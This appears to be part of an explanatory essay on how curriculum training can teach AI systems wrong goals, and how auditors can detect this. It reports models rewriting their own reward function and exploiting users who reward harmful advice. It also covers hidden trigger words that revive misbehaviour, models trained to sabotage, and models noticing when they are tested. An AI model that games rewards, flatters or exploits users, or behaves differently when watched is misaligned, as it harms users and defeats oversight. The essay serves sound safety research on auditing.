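The two goals don't have to match perfectly. In a game that rewarded only opening chests, the student trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so looking for more keys was usually worthwhile. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

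This is a particular risk for curricula because designers often make early stages easy by removing variation. A little variation can help a lot, but the amount that works in one task may be too little in another. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and the student then found coins anywhere. In a maze with cheese in the upper right corner, however, the student kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

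The researchers built these ambiguities on purpose, for small networks playing simple games. The experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, but they don't measure how often this happens with a typical curriculum.

### Gaming that spreads to later tasks

If the reward is flawed, an early stage can teach the student to exploit it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a curriculum of environments that were increasingly open to gaming and rewarded the models for gaming them. In environments kept out of training, the models sometimes rewrote the function that calculated their reward, although no stage had trained them to do so.

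This happened in less than 1% of cases. Neither retraining on behaviour without gaming nor training the models to be harmless eliminated it. In an ordinary curriculum, the teacher might promote a student like this at every stage, because gaming raises the score that the stopping criterion uses.

Uuk and colleagues call the evidence "weakly plausible", their term for positive evidence with significant weaknesses. The main weakness is that the curriculum was artificial, so it is unclear how readily the same behaviour would arise in normal training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) add in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that the result is hard to reproduce because the models were closed and the published details of their training were limited.

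Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to advise simulated users. Half of the users gave higher rewards for advice they wanted to hear, even if it would harm them. Larger models exploited these users less when acting as a therapist (the correlation with size was −0.84), but more when acting as a general chatbot that users asked about trying something harmful (+0.81). In further tests, the researchers traced the reversal to features such as the role and how clearly the prompt showed that a user was easy to exploit.

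A model that is relatively safe in one environment may be among the worst in another. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would go wrong. The exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which was predictive in environments where the model had to infer what the user wanted.

The same study found that models have some protection when they learn only from their own answers, because they rarely produce harmful ones. Training on answers from other sources bypasses this protection. Hints might also weaken it by leading the student to answers it would rarely write unaided, but Eshuijs and colleagues didn't test that.

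### What the wording of a prompt can change

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to game the environments used in Anthropic's own training. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, this led to wider misbehaviour, both in safety tests and in realistic tasks. Changing the training prompts to present the gaming as acceptable substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour, so what the models learned from gaming depended on how the prompts described it.

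*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in four smaller experiments with supervised training. In one, every training example was a program that passed the visible test by cheating. When the prompts openly asked for such programs, the model learned less cheating. With two of the four prompts tested, it wrote correct programs more often than before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the meaning of the added text mattered.

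The effect can depend on a single word. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

The unwanted behaviour may also remain without ordinary tests detecting it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, the rate of such answers rose to as much as 8.7%.

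Prompts that excuse bad behaviour in training can become triggers in the same way. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the researchers reused that prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the model's answers were harmful or hostile, compared with 11.6% when the model had trained on false answers it had written itself. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tests a newer version of the technique, reports that every prompt resembling the training prompts increased misbehaviour.

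None of these experiments used the kind of hint a teacher gives for a mathematics problem. But a hint is also extra text that the student sees in training and not in use, so its wording could affect what the student learns, and similar wording could later bring that behaviour back.

### Keeping a record

An audit of a curriculum starts with a record of every task and its answer key, the exact text of every hint, and every decision to end a stage, with the scores used to make it. The record should also include discarded runs and a copy of the student from each switch between stages. In the grid example, nobody could tell without the stopping points that one more step would have reversed what the student learned.

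Even a complete record can show no sign of a problem. In CoinRun, it would show thousands of levels where the student reached the coin and correctly received 10 points.

### A separate examination

Next, someone other than the teacher should test the student without hints. An independent tester is more likely to move the coin in CoinRun, whereas one who shared the designers' assumption would leave it at the right-hand end and score the student highly.

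The examiner also needs to know how well a student with the wrong goal would score. In *CoinRun* (2023), a student trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained student may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Showing that a student rarely fails takes many tests. If the true failure rate is p, a student passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. With 300 tests, this probability is 5% when p is 0.99%, so a student that passes all 300 has a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

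A set of 300 tests could easily miss behaviour as rare as the reward tampering in Denison and colleagues' experiment. If the behaviour occurred in 0.1% of tests, the set would show no failures 74% of the time. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely, as they do with the tests that end a stage.

The bound also holds only if the tests resemble actual use. Suppose a student fails on 8.7% of questions about the sea and on no others, and 5% of users' questions are about the sea. Its overall failure rate is then 0.44%. In 300 questions drawn from real use, the examiner would see at least one failure 73% of the time. In 300 questions that never mention the sea, the examiner would see none and again calculate a bound of 1%. On a fishing website where every question is about the sea, the student's failure rate would be 8.7%, almost nine times that bound.

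Some evidence suggests that examiners can find serious problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which a person and an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, without flagging two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, so the test doesn't show how well the auditors would do against a model that conceals its behaviour.

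A student may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI found that a model's reasoning about tests and rewards could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, reports that a model sometimes considers, without prompting, how its actions in training will shape future models.

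### Listing what the student has never seen

The examiner can use the record to list features that always appeared together, such as the coin and the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun, or the colour yellow and the diagonal line in the maze. Each pair needs a test that separates the two features, and the designer can add similar cases to the training tasks. The results with 2% of CoinRun levels suggest that a few of these cases may be enough.

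A program can do much of this work. Ten yes-or-no features form 45 pairs with four combinations each, so there are 180 combinations to look up. But some failures may depend on three or more features at once, and there are 1,024 combinations of all ten features. With 30 features, there are more than a billion.

The list can contain only features that someone thought to record, and it doesn't show how far an effect will spread. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and programs with security flaws. When the flawed programs made up 20% of the data, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to less than 0.4% of general questions. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a way of writing text in a program. An examiner could have noticed that all the code in the training data was flawed, but testing general questions with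 answers formatted as code would have been a less obvious step.

### Retraining without a suspect hint

If a hint looks suspect on examination, the designer can go back to a copy of the student from before the hint appeared, replace the hint and repeat the rest of the training. The new hint should help about as much as the old one, because deleting the hint would also lower the pass rate, and the original and retrained students would then differ in how much they had learned. The experiments on prompt wording show that such a replacement can change the outcome even when the behaviour in training is the same.

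Training the finished student further is a poor substitute. After a model had learned from insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Its answers to ordinary questions became almost entirely harmless, but it still misbehaved 0.41% of the time with the Python format, about ten times as often as without the format.

One retrained student isn't enough for a comparison. In another of their experiments, models that differed only in their random starting conditions adopted an unwanted persona in anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers to the same prompt. If each student takes 96 GPU-hours to train, as in SOAR, testing one new hint by training five students with it and five with the old one takes 960 GPU-hours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could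 help a designer decide what to test first.

Replacing one hint may also fail to show what the student learned from it if another hint expresses the same idea in different words, like the overlapping principles in KnowRL, because the student would still learn the idea from the other hint.

### Reading the hints

A person should also read the hints. This can quickly reveal a leaked answer, such as HiLL's "just above 25" for a problem whose answer was 25. It is less likely to reveal that "Respond" will have a different effect from "Behave". *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass an automated screen and still make a model misaligned.

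The reader can compare the hints with the student's written reasoning, but the choice of tasks affects how informative that reasoning is. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) added hints to test questions and had another model look for the hints' influence in the student's reasoning. They scored this monitor by multiplying the share of influenced cases it caught by the share of uninfluenced cases it cleared. A monitor that is right on 80% of each group scores 0.64.

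A model with 4 billion parameters reached a peak score of 0.54 after training on mathematics, code and science, and 0.63 when the training also included instruction-following tasks. Very hard mathematics problems brought almost no improvement compared with medium ones. Better task performance didn't reliably make the reasoning more informative, so a rising test score isn't evidence that the student has become easier to check.

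### Whether a chosen curriculum is easier to inspect

A chosen curriculum can be easier to inspect than a large body of data that nobody selected. The five Minecraft mazes in Matiisen and colleagues' handmade list fit on a page. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, a powerful teacher needs only 5 or 15 steps for the grid, and a person could check each one. A designer can also change one stage and train again, whereas with unselected data people may not know which features occur together.

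However, a short curriculum can teach a bad policy as easily as a good one. Zhang and colleagues' results apply to any policy the teacher chooses. The researchers also point out that teaching is mathematically similar to data poisoning, in which an attacker uses training data to impose a policy. The teacher's choices can also remove accidental variety that the student could have used to tell which goal was right.

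Curricula written by models are often too long to read in full. SOAR's teacher writes 256 exercises per round, or 51,200 in 200 rounds. If one exercise in 1,000 were harmful, a person who read 300 at random would have only a 26% chance of seeing a harmful one.

The argument is therefore convincing for a short curriculum with a complete record, but much weaker for one that a trained teacher generates. In the second case, designers could mix in some tasks that the teacher didn't choose. The CoinRun result suggests that even a small share of such tasks can help, but the levels added in that experiment varied the coin's position, which was exactly what the student needed to see.
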